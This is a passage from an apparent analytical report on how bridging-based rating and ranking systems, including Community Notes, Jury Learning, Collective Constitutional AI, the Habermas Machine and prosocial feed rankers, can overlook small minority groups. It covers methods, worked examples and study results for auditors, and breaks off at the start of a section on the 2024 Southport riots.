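A panel may include only a few people who are, for example, both Indigenous and without a degree. Ten raters who each judge 350 conversations produce 3,500 ratings, but if two of the ten are unusually strict, a simple count will make the whole group look strict.

To deal with this, Homan and colleagues used a *Bayesian multilevel model*, which estimates the effects of individual people, individual items and groups at the same time. Their full dataset covered 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, with 252 raters in the United States and India. In simplified form, the model adds up

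perceived danger = conversation's effect + rater's own strictness + effects of race, gender, age and education + effects of race combined with each of the others

and then adds random variation. Below a lower threshold, the predicted rating is "safe". Above an upper one it is "unsafe", and in between it is "unsure".

In an invented example, the upper threshold is 1.0 and the random variation has a standard deviation of 1. The conversation contributes 0.5, and the rater's race and her gender contribute 0.1 each. The total of 0.7 gives a 38% chance of an "unsafe" rating. If women of her race react more strongly than the separate effects imply, the combination adds, say, 0.3 and raises the chance to 50%. If she is also individually strict, another 0.5 raises it to 69%. Separating these effects keeps one woman's strictness from distorting the estimate for all women of her race.

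The method helps with small groups because it also uses ratings from people outside them. Ratings by all women help to estimate the effect of gender, and ratings by everyone help to estimate how alarming each conversation is. Only the extra effect of a combination of traits has to be estimated from the few people who have that combination. The method produces a range of plausible values with probabilities attached, and the range is wider when there is less data.

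Race alone had little clear effect in the main results, but some combinations of race and gender did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely. Indigenous raters reacted more strongly to serious content. Among women of average age and education, the estimated chance of an Indigenous rater calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, a rise of 33 points, compared with 11 points for White raters.

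The data included only ten Indigenous raters, too few to be a representative sample whatever model is used. Among people with no education beyond high school, the odds of Indigenous raters calling a conversation unsafe were an estimated 3.12 times those of White raters. But the 95% range ran from 0.79 to 15.71, so their odds could be slightly lower than those of White raters or many times higher. The model also combines race with only one other characteristic at a time, so it would have no term for a concern specific to, say, older Indigenous women without degrees.

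The share of variation explained stayed at about 60% when the combinations were included. As with an added axis in Community Notes, modeling a few people more accurately barely changes the overall fit, so the estimates for each group are more useful to an audit than the overall fit is. For tight budgets, Homan and colleagues recommend recruiting more raters per item and giving each rater fewer items.

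### How far a group agrees with itself

A panel's average means more when its members share a judgment. Rastogi and colleagues tested this with 30 groups, formed from two genders, three age bands and five ethnic categories. They recruited 23 people for each group, and each person judged 50 of 1,000 images. Their measure is

group association index = agreement among members / agreement between members and non-members

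A value above 1 means members agree with each other more than with outsiders. The agreement figures range from about 0, the level expected by chance, to 1 for complete agreement.

| Raters | Agreement among members | Agreement with non-members | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| South Asian | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1.04 |
| Black | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Black, aged 28–43 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.29 |
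| Black, aged 18–27 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 |

Among single categories, only the result for Black raters remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. It arose mainly because they disagreed with raters outside the group. Younger Black raters also agreed more with each other. For Black raters aged 44 and over, the index was 1.06 and not significant after correction. An auditor who treated Black raters as one group would therefore average a fairly cohesive younger group with a less cohesive older one.

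Even the highest agreement in the table is only 0.33, but demographic panels can still be useful. The images covered many subjects, and people who disagree about violent or sexual pictures may still agree about an attack on their own community. The congregation could have an index near 1 across all notes and still be unanimous about the prayer, so an auditor should calculate the index separately for notes about the group.

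The design also limits what the study can show about any single image. After the researchers removed careless raters, each of the 30 groups supplied about one rating per image, and each ethnic category about six. That is enough to find patterns across 1,000 images, but an auditor assessing a single note needs ratings from many more members of each group.

Experts were not a reliable substitute for the panel. Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged every image, and they often accepted images with stereotypes that the panel found harmful. With violent images, the experts were sometimes stricter than the panel. The researchers had favoured images on which the experts were divided, so the study can't show how often experts and ordinary raters disagree in general. Images that all five experts had called unsafe made up 44% of the original collection but only 5.5% of the sample.

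### Who may speak for the group

The categories in a dataset can differ greatly from the communities people recognise. To protect raters' privacy, Homan and colleagues combined Native Americans, Alaska Natives, Indigenous Mexicans, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders into one group of ten raters. They acknowledge that this loses differences in language, culture and experience. They also combined four Middle Eastern or North African raters with three others who had chosen "Other" or given no answer. That combined group had one of the clearest differences from White raters, but it doesn't correspond to any community that could be asked what the difference meant.

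Organisations that represent a group can supply knowledge that a random panel lacks. A disability charity, for example, may have seen the same false claim lead to abuse many times. But its staff have their own views, and may care more than its poorest members do about the organisation's reputation. Expertise in one kind of discrimination also doesn't seem to guarantee fair treatment of another group. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues cite earlier research in which a classifier trained on expert labels flagged posts in Black-aligned English as sexist at nearly twice the rate of posts in White-aligned English.

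A person can also belong to two groups whose interests conflict. Suppose a note accurately reports that a prayer hall excludes Dalits. Higher-caste members of the congregation might call the note harmful because it could provoke attacks on the hall, while Dalit members might call it the first note they had seen that protects them. If the panel is 80% higher-caste and each side is unanimous, 80% will vote against the note. Reporting this only as the congregation's judgment would let the higher-caste members speak for the Dalits they exclude.

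No recruitment method removes this problem, but an auditor can avoid hiding it behind an average. The report should give results for subgroups that members have named themselves, the reasons members gave for disagreeing with the majority, and how each member was recruited. Rastogi and colleagues add that researchers shouldn't use a group's apparent sensitivity in ratings to decide whether to consult it. A community that gives low harm scores may have become used to abuse.

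### Flag, weight or veto

The panel's verdict can *flag* a note for investigation, count for extra *weight* in the score, or act as a *veto* that keeps the note from appearing. The case for giving the panel more power is that its members bear the harm, but a panel can be mistaken or unrepresentative, and if it wrongly blocks an accurate note, other readers lose that note.

The choice affects how many objections the rule should require. The table shows how often a randomly chosen panel of 12 would reach each of two possible triggers.

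| Share of all members who see danger | At least 3 of 12 object | At least 6 of 12 object |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | Under 0.1% |
| 30% | 75% | 12% |
| 70% | Over 99% | 96% |

Suppose that 10% of members see danger in almost any note about the community, and that 30% recognise the danger in a truly dangerous note because it mainly threatens women who go to the hall alone. Selecting notes that receive at least six objections would usually miss the dangerous note. A threshold of three would usually catch it, but would also select one harmless note in nine. If 50 of 1,000 notes were dangerous in this way and the rest harmless, the threshold of three would select about 37 dangerous notes and 105 harmless ones.

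This result is reasonable for a flag, because investigators would read 142 notes instead of 1,000, but it would be poor for a veto, because the system would block nearly three harmless notes for every dangerous one. A trigger of six is safer for a veto, but it mainly protects the group's majority.

#### Giving members seats on a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed proposal for giving affected groups' judgments extra weight. A moderation system's operator sets the makeup of a jury, for example 12 seats with three for Black women. A model trained on past ratings predicts how each individual rater would judge a new comment. The program fills the seats with randomly chosen raters who fit the description and averages their predicted ratings. It does this for 100 juries, and the median of the averages decides the outcome.

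"Jury Learning" argues that every classifier already relies on a jury of raters, even if nobody chose them. In its dataset, 74% of the raters behind the standard model were White. When 16 moderators from Discord and Reddit composed their own juries, they gave non-White raters 2.9 times as much representation, and many prioritized the groups that the sample comments attacked. On average, the new juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. Pairs of raters disagreed 46% of the time on the reversed cases, compared with 37% on the others.

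The protection a seat provides depends on the decision rule. In the example with 1,000 raters, 10% of members and 80% of non-members approved the harmful note. On a 12-seat jury filled in proportion, a group that makes up 4% of raters would usually have one seat or none. With two seats, expected approval falls to 68%, just below the 70% the note needs to pass the Community Notes threshold when the global mean is 0.3. Under a simple majority rule, the group would need six seats to stop the note. The designer would have to justify the number of seats openly, which Gordon and colleagues regard as an advantage over letting it depend on who happened to rate.

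"Jury Learning" recommends publishing a jury's composition and letting people challenge it, much as lawyers can challenge the exclusion of a juror. It also warns that a designer could choose prejudiced jurors, by accident or on purpose, and that the method does not guarantee a fair outcome. When jurors come from a very small group, publishing detailed descriptions of them might also reveal who they are.

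The jurors' votes on a new comment are predictions, which is a serious limitation for harms that depend on new knowledge. For example, training a model on people's past reactions to insults doesn't give it the information needed to detect that one line of a prayer has been mistranslated. The method did predict individual raters' scores considerably better than the standard model, with an average error of 0.62 instead of 1.05 on the rating scale. The researchers also had to discard about 4% of the sampled juries because the data contained too few people with the requested combination of identities.

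#### When a veto might be justified

Konya and colleagues ranked the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders' statements by their lowest approval in any listed group, which gave each group something close to a veto. That suits a joint declaration, which is worth little if one party rejects it, but a factual note may be accurate and useful to others even if a group dislikes it.

Supporters of a veto can answer that some harms cannot be reversed. If a note reveals where members of a persecuted sect meet, it makes little sense to count their objections as a few extra votes. An investigation that takes a week may also come too late. Opponents can point to accurate notes about abuse by a religious leader, which the leader's supporters would have a strong motive to call dangerous.

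A temporary hold on narrow grounds would address much of both arguments. Members could stop a note for a few days by showing that it identifies someone at risk or contains a specific mistranslation, and a reviewer from outside the panel would then check the claim. Objections on other grounds would flag the note without stopping it. Extra weight suits ranked feeds better, because moving a post down a few places does less damage if the panel is wrong. None of these options works for notes the panel never sees, so the random sample is still necessary.

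### Language models as stand-ins for the panel

Recruiting 60 people from a small community can take months, but a language model can generate answers for 60 imaginary members within minutes. The experimental feed ranker that estimated the reactions of an average Republican and an average Democrat already used a model in place of people. An auditor might be tempted to do the same for a religious minority.

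Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested how well 45 models could predict the spread of people's answers to questions from 20 datasets, including opinion surveys and moral dilemmas. In outline, the score is

100 × (1 − distance between predicted and real answers / distance between an even split and real answers)

A perfect prediction scores 100 and a prediction of an even split scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Suppose 90% of members consider a note dangerous. Predicting an even split would be off by 40 points, while predicting 66% would be off by 24 and score 40. An auditor who relied on the 66% prediction would know which way the majority leaned but would think that about a third of the members saw no danger, when the true share was 10%.

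The models did worse when they had to answer for a particular group instead of the general population. The loss was 1.2 points for groups defined by gender, 4.8 for those defined by religious affiliation and 9.9 for those defined by level of religiosity. Hu and colleagues had selected the questions on which groups differed most, so the loss would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, but an audit is concerned with the questions on which a group differs from others. The researchers couldn't test combinations such as older Latina women, because the surveys included too few people from each.

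Further training to follow instructions improved models' predictions on questions that most people answered alike, but worsened them on the questions that divided people most. Hu and colleagues explain that such training rewards a model for settling on one good answer, whereas a simulated panel has to reproduce disagreement. They also cite work by Cheng and others (2023) and Wang and others (2025) on models that portray groups as more uniform than they are. Such a portrayal would be especially misleading for the congregation divided by caste, because it would leave out the dissenting members.

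These results come from models that are well out of date. Scores rose with model size and were closely related to performance on a test of knowledge and reasoning, so current models may do considerably better. Zhang and colleagues also found that models could express a wider range of values when asked to, even though their default answers in English matched only 41% of people's preferences. The grouped test used general opinion surveys, so a model might do better or worse at predicting who will find a note dangerous.

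Even if average scores improved, simulations could still misrepresent small groups. A model can learn a large religion's views from surveys and books, but its training data may include almost nothing written by members of one congregation. Simulating 1,000 members instead of 60 would shrink the calculated margin of error without adding any information about real members. The auditor would have to recruit the panel anyway to check the simulated answers. Hu and colleagues also warn that replacing marginalised people with simulations takes away their chance to influence decisions that affect them.

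Simulated members can still help to prepare a panel. An auditor could use them to find confusing questions in a draft survey, or to search thousands of notes for ones that real members should read first. If the search selects 100 notes, the panel should also read a random sample of the rest. If members find 20% of the selected notes harmful and 6% of the sample, the search has helped them find harmful notes faster, but an auditor who relied only on the selected notes would miss most of the harmful ones in a large archive.

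## Audits of language models and feeds built on bridged judgments

A panel can judge individual notes, but some systems use thousands of bridged judgments to produce new text or feed rankings. Developers have trained language models on statements or notes that both sides approved, used models to draft statements for divided groups, and re-ranked social media feeds to favour posts that appeal to both parties. The published evaluations mostly compare parties, opinions or topics, but a few include results for other groups.

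### A model trained on principles from Polis

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. The two organisations wanted the public to choose the principles that guide a chatbot.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who had read about and discussed generative AI. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company had no data on race. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant entries, leaving 275 statements.

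Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers ranked the statements by group-informed consensus, which multiplies the two groups' agreement rates. They worked down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list of principles. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, equivalent to about 85% agreement in each group. A statement with 95% agreement in one group and 70% in the other would score 0.665 and be excluded.

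Each statement received about 140 votes on average, so a community that made up 2% of participants would have cast about three of them. Suppose 90% of other people agreed with a statement and every member of the community disagreed. If the members were spread evenly across the two opinion groups, the score would fall only from 0.81 to 0.78. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. This is a fair description of what happens to a minority spread across both groups, but it is not quite right for the groups themselves, since either could block a statement.

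Bridging didn't exclude every outside group, however. Three statements about making AI accessible to people with disabilities qualified, and the researchers merged them into one principle. Anthropic's own list discouraged discrimination but had no specific principle on accessibility. A group can therefore benefit from bridging when most people sympathise with its needs, but it is likely to do worse when those needs have become a partisan issue. One of the researchers' starting statements was that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and they had labelled it potentially controversial. If 90% of one opinion group and 50% of the other supported such a statement, it would score 0.45 and fail.

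The researchers then rewrote the statements as instructions, for example to choose the most respectful response. In *constitutional AI*, a model compares possible responses using instructions like these, and developers use its choices to train the chatbot. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's standard ones, and kept everything else the same.

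#### The bias test

Huang and colleagues measured social bias with BBQ, a set of questions about short scenarios. Some scenarios leave out the facts needed to answer, and the team looked at bias in those. In an invented example, a deaf applicant and a hearing applicant attend a job interview, and the model is asked which of them was unqualified. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model shows bias if it picks the answer that fits a stereotype. BBQ's nine dimensions include religion, disability and gender identity, but not caste or language.

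| Measure | Public principles | Standard principles |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ bias | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 (± 9.1) | 8.0 (± 9.2) |

The fall in bias was comparatively large for disability. The model with the public's principles was also less biased than Claude Instant 1.2, a commercial model of the time, on six of the nine dimensions. This early audit tested a bridged output on characteristics that the bridging score had not used, and the result was encouraging.

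It doesn't show that bridging reduced the bias, though, because the comparison was with a list that a company wrote, not one that the same participants chose by another rule. To isolate the effect of bridging, researchers could train a third model on the 95 ideas with the highest overall support in the same vote. Huang and colleagues released the votes and their code, so anyone can repeat the selection. They chose not to analyse the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups.

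The lower bias might also reflect a general reluctance to commit to an answer. In a separate test of political opinions, the model with the public's principles gave answers that were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans in every part of the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this was because it declined to answer more often. When a BBQ scenario doesn't include enough facts to answer, declining to choose is the right response, so greater reluctance could lower all nine bias scores without changing how the model treats anyone in an ordinary conversation. An auditor could check this by testing whether the model names the right person, whatever that person's group, in the scenarios that do include the facts.

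BBQ tests for stereotypes in short answers and leaves many other harms untested. A model with a perfect score could still mistranslate a prayer, repeat a false claim about a sect in a long essay, or give worse advice to someone who writes in a minority dialect. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that automated measures may miss the harm they are meant to detect.

People also chatted with both models and compared them for harm. The standard model scored 22 points and the other model 0, which would mean raters favoured one of them about 53% of the time. The paper calls this measure "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it isn't clear which model did better. The raters were ordinary crowdworkers, not a panel from any affected group.

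Huang and colleagues suggest that the accessibility principle may explain the lower disability bias, but they did not directly test whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing and evaluating such principles, noted that nobody had yet investigated whether models trained on them follow a specific one. The models Huang and colleagues tested are now several generations old, so their scores do not indicate how current models would score. The design is still useful because an auditor can train two models that differ only in whose judgments they use, then compare their scores for each group.

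### Group statements and minority opinions

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and others introduced in 2024, writes a statement that a group of people with different views might all endorse. It doesn't model a left–right axis, but it shares bridging's aim of finding agreement among people who disagree. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes its main components, which work as follows:

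1. Each participant writes down an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts several possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, based on that person's written opinion.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select one draft.
5. Participants criticise the chosen statement, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a revised one.

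In a large British study, participants generally preferred its statements to those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share at more than 56%. The groups also ended up less divided than they began, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026). The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave minority opinions more weight than their numbers alone would.

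That is good news for people who hold a minority opinion, but a minority opinion isn't the same as a minority group. A minority opinion is the answer fewer people gave to the question under discussion. Suppose ten people discuss whether their council should hold its meetings online. Six are in favour and four against. Two of the ten are deaf, one on each side, and both need captions whatever the council decides. A statement could give the two opinions exactly 60% and 40% of the weight and never mention captions. A measure of how fairly it treated majority and minority opinions would not detect that omission.

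Unlike a rating system, the Habermas Machine lets the deaf participants explain in words what the statement has left out. If they do, the others may well agree to add it. But they have to be in the group, and a randomly chosen group of five has about an 82% chance of including nobody from a community that makes up 4% of the population. The predicted rankings also show only which draft a person would prefer, not whether one of the drafts would endanger them.

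An auditor could measure what happens to such concerns with a simple survival rate:

survival rate = concerns that appear in the final statement / concerns that participants raised

An audit should compare concerns that equally few participants raised, some about a disability or a religious practice and others about something else. If 30% of the first kind survive and 50% of the second, the system is losing more of the first kind than rarity alone would explain. The study's questions and data are public, so at least part of this comparison is possible.

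*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a more basic objection from Volpe (2025), who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. In practice, this could harm an outside group, because people can sometimes agree more easily if they leave out a concern that only two of them share.

A follow-on project, *Habermolt* (2026), delegates the discussion to AI representatives, so people don't have to keep returning to read and write as it develops. This could help members of a small community who are asked to take part in every consultation. But a representative that had no information about why its user feared a particular translation would have the same weakness as a simulated panel member.

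### Feeds ranked for agreement between parties

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* reports an experiment that tested five new rankings of Facebook, Reddit and X feeds on 9,386 Americans from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the new rankings, which a browser extension applied on their computer, or to a control group that saw the platforms' ordinary feeds. The main outcome was *affective polarisation*, how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

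| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion and respect | −0.015 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, threats and outrage | −0.042* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political or social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 |
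| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of each party | −0.020 |
| Add News | Added posts from reliable news sources across the spectrum | −0.044* |

The effects are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks those statistically significant at the 5% level. Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. As part of this, the gap between the parties on a 100-point scale of warmth narrowed by about 1.5 points. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes.

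Only Diverse Approval selects posts by expected approval from people who usually disagree. The two rankings with "bridging" in their names score posts on tone, regardless of who might like them. Diverse Approval's effect on polarisation could easily be zero, so the overall result is weak evidence for bridging in the first, stricter sense.

#### Results by ethnicity and gender

The researchers also compared White participants with everyone else, and men with everyone else. The table combines all five rankings and gives the effects in standard deviations.

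| Participants | Polarisation | Experience on the platforms | Political knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.026 | −0.032 | +0.019 |
| Not White | −0.026 | −0.049 | −0.108 |
| Men | −0.020 | −0.036 | +0.033 |
| Not men | −0.032 | −0.040 | −0.074 |

Polarisation fell by about the same amount among White and other participants. The clearest gaps are in political knowledge, which the researchers measured by asking people to tell real headlines from altered ones. The gaps by ethnicity and by gender are both significant at the 5% level. Of the 24 such comparisons in the full results, including those by party, seven are significant, and chance alone would produce about one. This suggests that the rankings affected some groups differently. But the results combine all five rankings, so an auditor can't tell whether bridging contributed to these differences.

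"Not White" covers about a third of the sample and mixes Black, Asian, Hispanic and Native American participants, whose experiences could differ in opposite directions. The questionnaire recorded these categories separately, so a finer comparison is possible, but it had no questions about religion or disability. Even if it had, a community that made up 2% of the sample would have had about 29 members in the Diverse Approval group and 55 in the control group. With so few people, a simple comparison would reliably detect only effects of about 0.64 standard deviations or larger, more than 20 times the overall effect on polarisation.

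Recruiting more members would solve the sample-size problem, but the experiment would still measure effects only on the people who saw the posts, and a post may harm other people. If Democrats and Republicans share a prejudice against a small sect, posts that express it could make them feel warmer towards each other. The experiment would record only this improvement, because none of its survey outcomes concerned attitudes to religious minorities or other groups outside the party divide.

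#### How the rankings might treat a small community

The design of Diverse Approval gives reasons to look for such harm. It removed every post it classified as political or social, and drew replacements mainly from news organisations, civil society groups, governors and national legislators. From mid-November, it also excluded replacements about city or state issues. A congregation's post about an attack on its prayer hall could therefore disappear from a member's feed, and the replacement would probably be about a national issue.

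The tone-based rankings should protect small groups by lowering posts that attack people's identity, but they could also harm those groups by lowering victims' accounts of attacks, which may sound angry or alarming. Suppose one post describes such an attack and another thanks the local fire brigade. The first ranking averages scores for six positive qualities. The invented scores below run from 0 to 1, and any score not shown is zero.

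| Quality | Weight | Account of the attack | Thanks to the fire brigade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal story | 1/6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Compassion | 1/6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Reasoning | 1/6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Respect | 1/6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Affinity (shared interests) | 1/6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Score without penalties | | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Fearmongering | −1/6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Moral outrage | −1/18 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Toxicity | −1/8 | 0.4 | 0 |
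| Score with penalties | | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The account of the attack ranks first under Uprank Bridging and second when the ranking also penalises toxicity and outrage. The version with penalties was one of the two that significantly reduced polarisation, so a designer who looked only at the main outcome would choose it.

The researchers recorded 196 million items that participants saw. With access to those records, an auditor could count how often each ranking removed or lowered posts about a particular group, then ask members of that group which of those posts had mattered to them.

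### AI writers that learn from published notes

X admitted the first AI note writer to Community Notes in September 2025. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) set out a plan in which both people and language models would write notes, only people would rate them, and the ratings would help improve the models. A year later, the number of notes published each day had risen by 86%, according to Miller and colleagues.

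A model trained this way could repeat the publication rule's omissions. It would learn to write more notes like the one with the mistranslated prayer, because that note was published.

Raters can judge only the notes that reach them. In the largest writer, past ratings or outcomes shape five earlier steps:

1. **Choosing posts.** A model predicts which posts will get a published note, and the writer skips most of the others.
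2. **Drafting.** One of the two models that write drafts has had extra training on Community Notes data.
3. **Picking a draft.** A smaller model trained on past ratings chooses between the drafts.
4. **Rejecting drafts.** One filter predicts whether raters will find a note helpful. Another compares it with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures.
5. **Deleting notes.** After the first few ratings, another model removes notes that are unlikely to be published.

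Small disadvantages at each step compound. If notes that protect a particular community were 10% less likely than other notes to survive each of the five steps, they would be 59% as likely to survive all five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). An auditor who tested only one step might dismiss the 10% gap as minor.

The first step loses a fair number of useful notes. In June 2026, the largest feed available to AI writers included 73.4% of the posts on which a human-written note had been published. After the selection model removed unpromising posts, that share fell to 55.8%, so the model had discarded about a quarter of the posts in the feed that had a published human note. The overall figure would hardly change if the model discarded half of such posts about one small religion.

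The deletion step matters most for knowledge that few raters have. It usually runs after five ratings, but can run after three or four if the model's confidence is high enough. The model's inputs include how many raters on each side of the bridging axis, and how many near the middle, found the note helpful, along with the reasons they ticked. If members of the congregation supply 4% of ratings, there is about an 82% chance that none of the first five raters is a member. The writer could therefore withdraw a correct translation before the note reaches anyone who can confirm it.

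X's quota for AI writers adds a further incentive to avoid such subjects. It depends on the writer's *hit rate*:

hit rate = (notes published − notes rejected) / all notes submitted

A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. X excludes undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings from the calculation, so a writer isn't penalised for correcting posts that hardly anyone sees. But it is penalised when many people rate a note without reaching agreement. If a volunteer built a writer to correct rumours about one minority, it might produce accurate notes that raters couldn't assess. It would then be allowed a tenth as many notes as a more successful general-purpose writer.

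AI writers could also help neglected groups that have few volunteer writers, if enough people can rate the results. They can start work on a post after a single user questions it, and the largest one is instructed to write in the post's language.

The published evaluations don't settle which effect is larger. Miller and colleagues compare topics, feeds, speed and the number of ratings that notes use, but not affected groups. They also report that 42% of posts with a published note had no note proposed by a human, and take this to mean that contributors found the AI's note good enough. For a rumour about a small community, it could equally mean that nobody who knew enough to write a better note saw the post.

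In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested a different AI writer on X. Raters approved a smaller share of its notes than of human notes (13.07% compared with 18.02%), partly because its notes appeared later and collected fewer ratings. They also rejected a smaller share (1.12% compared with 4.13%). Li and Bakker broke down the ratings by raters' ideology as well. This is a sensible check for political bias, but it uses much the same divide as the publication rule. The note with the mistranslated prayer would count as a success in either evaluation.

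X has released the code for the largest writer, including how it trains the models that choose posts and delete notes. An auditor could use this code to replay, in order, the early ratings of notes that members of a community consider protective, and count how many of those notes the deletion model would have removed before any member rated them.

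## Case reports and official reviews

The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published on 26 March 2026, contains an official warning about bridging and minorities. Meta had asked which countries, if any, it should leave out when it extends its notes beyond the United States. The Board neither endorsed nor opposed the expansion. Just Security's *The Meta Oversight Board's Advisory Opinion on Global Community Notes Rollout* points out that the Board's advice isn't binding.

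### The Board's reasoning on social division

Meta told the Board that its algorithm, like X's, learns who disagrees with whom only from past ratings. An expert gave the Board an example of a possible result. Contributors in a country with a prominent divide between liberals and conservatives may rate notes according to whether the post supports a particular football star. The algorithm will then learn the football divide, because that explains the ratings best. It would treat agreement between the star's fans and critics as bridging, even if they all belonged to the same religion and party.

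The Board is most concerned about countries where politics, ethnicity, religion, language and caste all contribute to conflict. A single measure of polarisation can't represent all of these separately. Like Ovadya and Thorburn, the Board warns that a prejudice shared by the dominant groups can serve as the "bridge", so that the system publishes a note that harms a minority. The Board thinks this is more likely when the minority has few contributors, for instance because its members have poor internet access. It warns that in a conflict, such a note could incite violence against a group that all the other parties dislike.

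The Board treated this risk as a reason to delay a launch. It also heard from experts who countered that the algorithm was not designed to capture every kind of disagreement, and that limited agreement across one divide can still give readers useful context in a society with several divides.

Other experts told the Board that nothing technical prevents the algorithm from handling several axes at once, and the Board agreed that this could reduce the risk. But as with any added axis, small groups would probably benefit least.

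### What the Board recommended

The Board advised "extreme caution" in countries where the divisions that drive violence don't fit a single axis, but it didn't ask Meta to exclude them permanently. It recommended that Meta start in places that resemble those where it already has data and test the system there before moving on to others. For countries in a crisis or a protracted conflict, the Board advised Meta not to introduce notes at all.

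The Board also advised Meta to give more weight to harm that notes cause than to harm they fail to prevent. In an audit, that would mean treating the harmful-shown rate as more serious than the protective-withheld rate. This priority is reasonable for a company deciding whether to launch a product, but the distinction may matter little to people attacked because of an uncorrected rumour.

Meta had already said it would check how the algorithm works in each market before launch and look for problems with language or participation. The Board urged Meta to publish the results before going ahead. The Board also asked for data at least equivalent to what X releases, including the text of every note, where it comes from, its ratings and status history, contributor enrolment, and users' requests for notes. Its one formal recommendation is that Meta give the Board its criteria for expansion every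 six months, with evidence of how it applied them to each country.

These measures would make audits much easier, but they wouldn't amount to an audit. The data on the Board's list doesn't include contributors' religion, caste or disability, or any judgment of whether a note caused harm. The Board also suggests consulting international rankings of polarisation, but acknowledges that they are less informative about the nature of a country's divisions than about their intensity. A ranking might show that a country is badly divided without showing which small group both sides would agree to blame.

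### The limits of the Board's evidence

Meta gave the Board only high-level metrics, in confidence, including the number of contributors, the number of notes written and published, and the average time to reach consensus in the United States. The Board says it therefore couldn't analyse how well the programme had worked. Most of its evidence comes from studies of X, and it warns that Meta's platforms differ from X in size, who uses them and how posts spread.

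Some of the people who advised the Board thought this was too little information. DiResta and Mantzarlis (2025), researchers at Georgetown University and Cornell Tech, called Meta's question practically unanswerable and urged the Board to decline it until Meta had released much more information. Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, asked for pilots and for researchers to have access to the data. The Board answered anyway, but made its advice conditional on later testing.

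The Board's evidence of harm to minorities is even weaker. A consortium of South Asian non-governmental organisations, which the Board doesn't name, presented "some evidence" of majorities dominating X's notes in India. The Board gives no example and says it is difficult to know how far the problem extends. It found the risk plausible enough for Meta to investigate, but that doesn't show that bridging commonly lets majorities dominate notes.

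### Meta's response

Meta replied in its *Community Notes PAO*, where it labelled the formal recommendation "implementing in part". As of autumn 2026, Meta had last updated the document on 5 June.

| The Board asked for | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| A report every six months during the first expansion | It intends to update the Board, with no stated interval |
| The criteria or risk matrix behind each decision | It will share any criteria it considers, which "may" include a risk matrix |
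| More weight for harms that notes cause | It notes the guidance, and adds that other considerations may matter |
| Public results from testing before launch | No commitment |
| Data equivalent to X's | No commitment to a release or a date |

The last two were requests in the body of the opinion, so Meta had no formal duty to answer them individually. Meta had earlier told the Board that it planned to publish downloadable data comparable to X's. In its June response, it offered only more details of how the programme works, through its online Transparency Center.

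In its response, Meta does not commit to measuring how notes affect any particular minority. Meta says that it already tracks many of the Board's factors when it decides which countries are at greatest risk, but those factors describe whole countries. If Meta reported that it published 8% of the notes in a country, after an average of 20 hours, the figures would not show whether those notes protected a religious minority there or repeated rumours about it.

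The Board has little leverage if Meta does no more than this. Just Security also cites reports that Meta has considered ending the Board's funding by 2028.

### The British riots of 2024

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in the north-west of England. False claims that he was a Muslim, an asylum seeker or a recent arrival by small boat spread online, and rioters in several towns attacked ethnic minority communities and hotels that housed asylum seekers. Demos, a British think tank, later examined a set of X posts about the attack and the riots. X's contributors had proposed notes for each of these posts.

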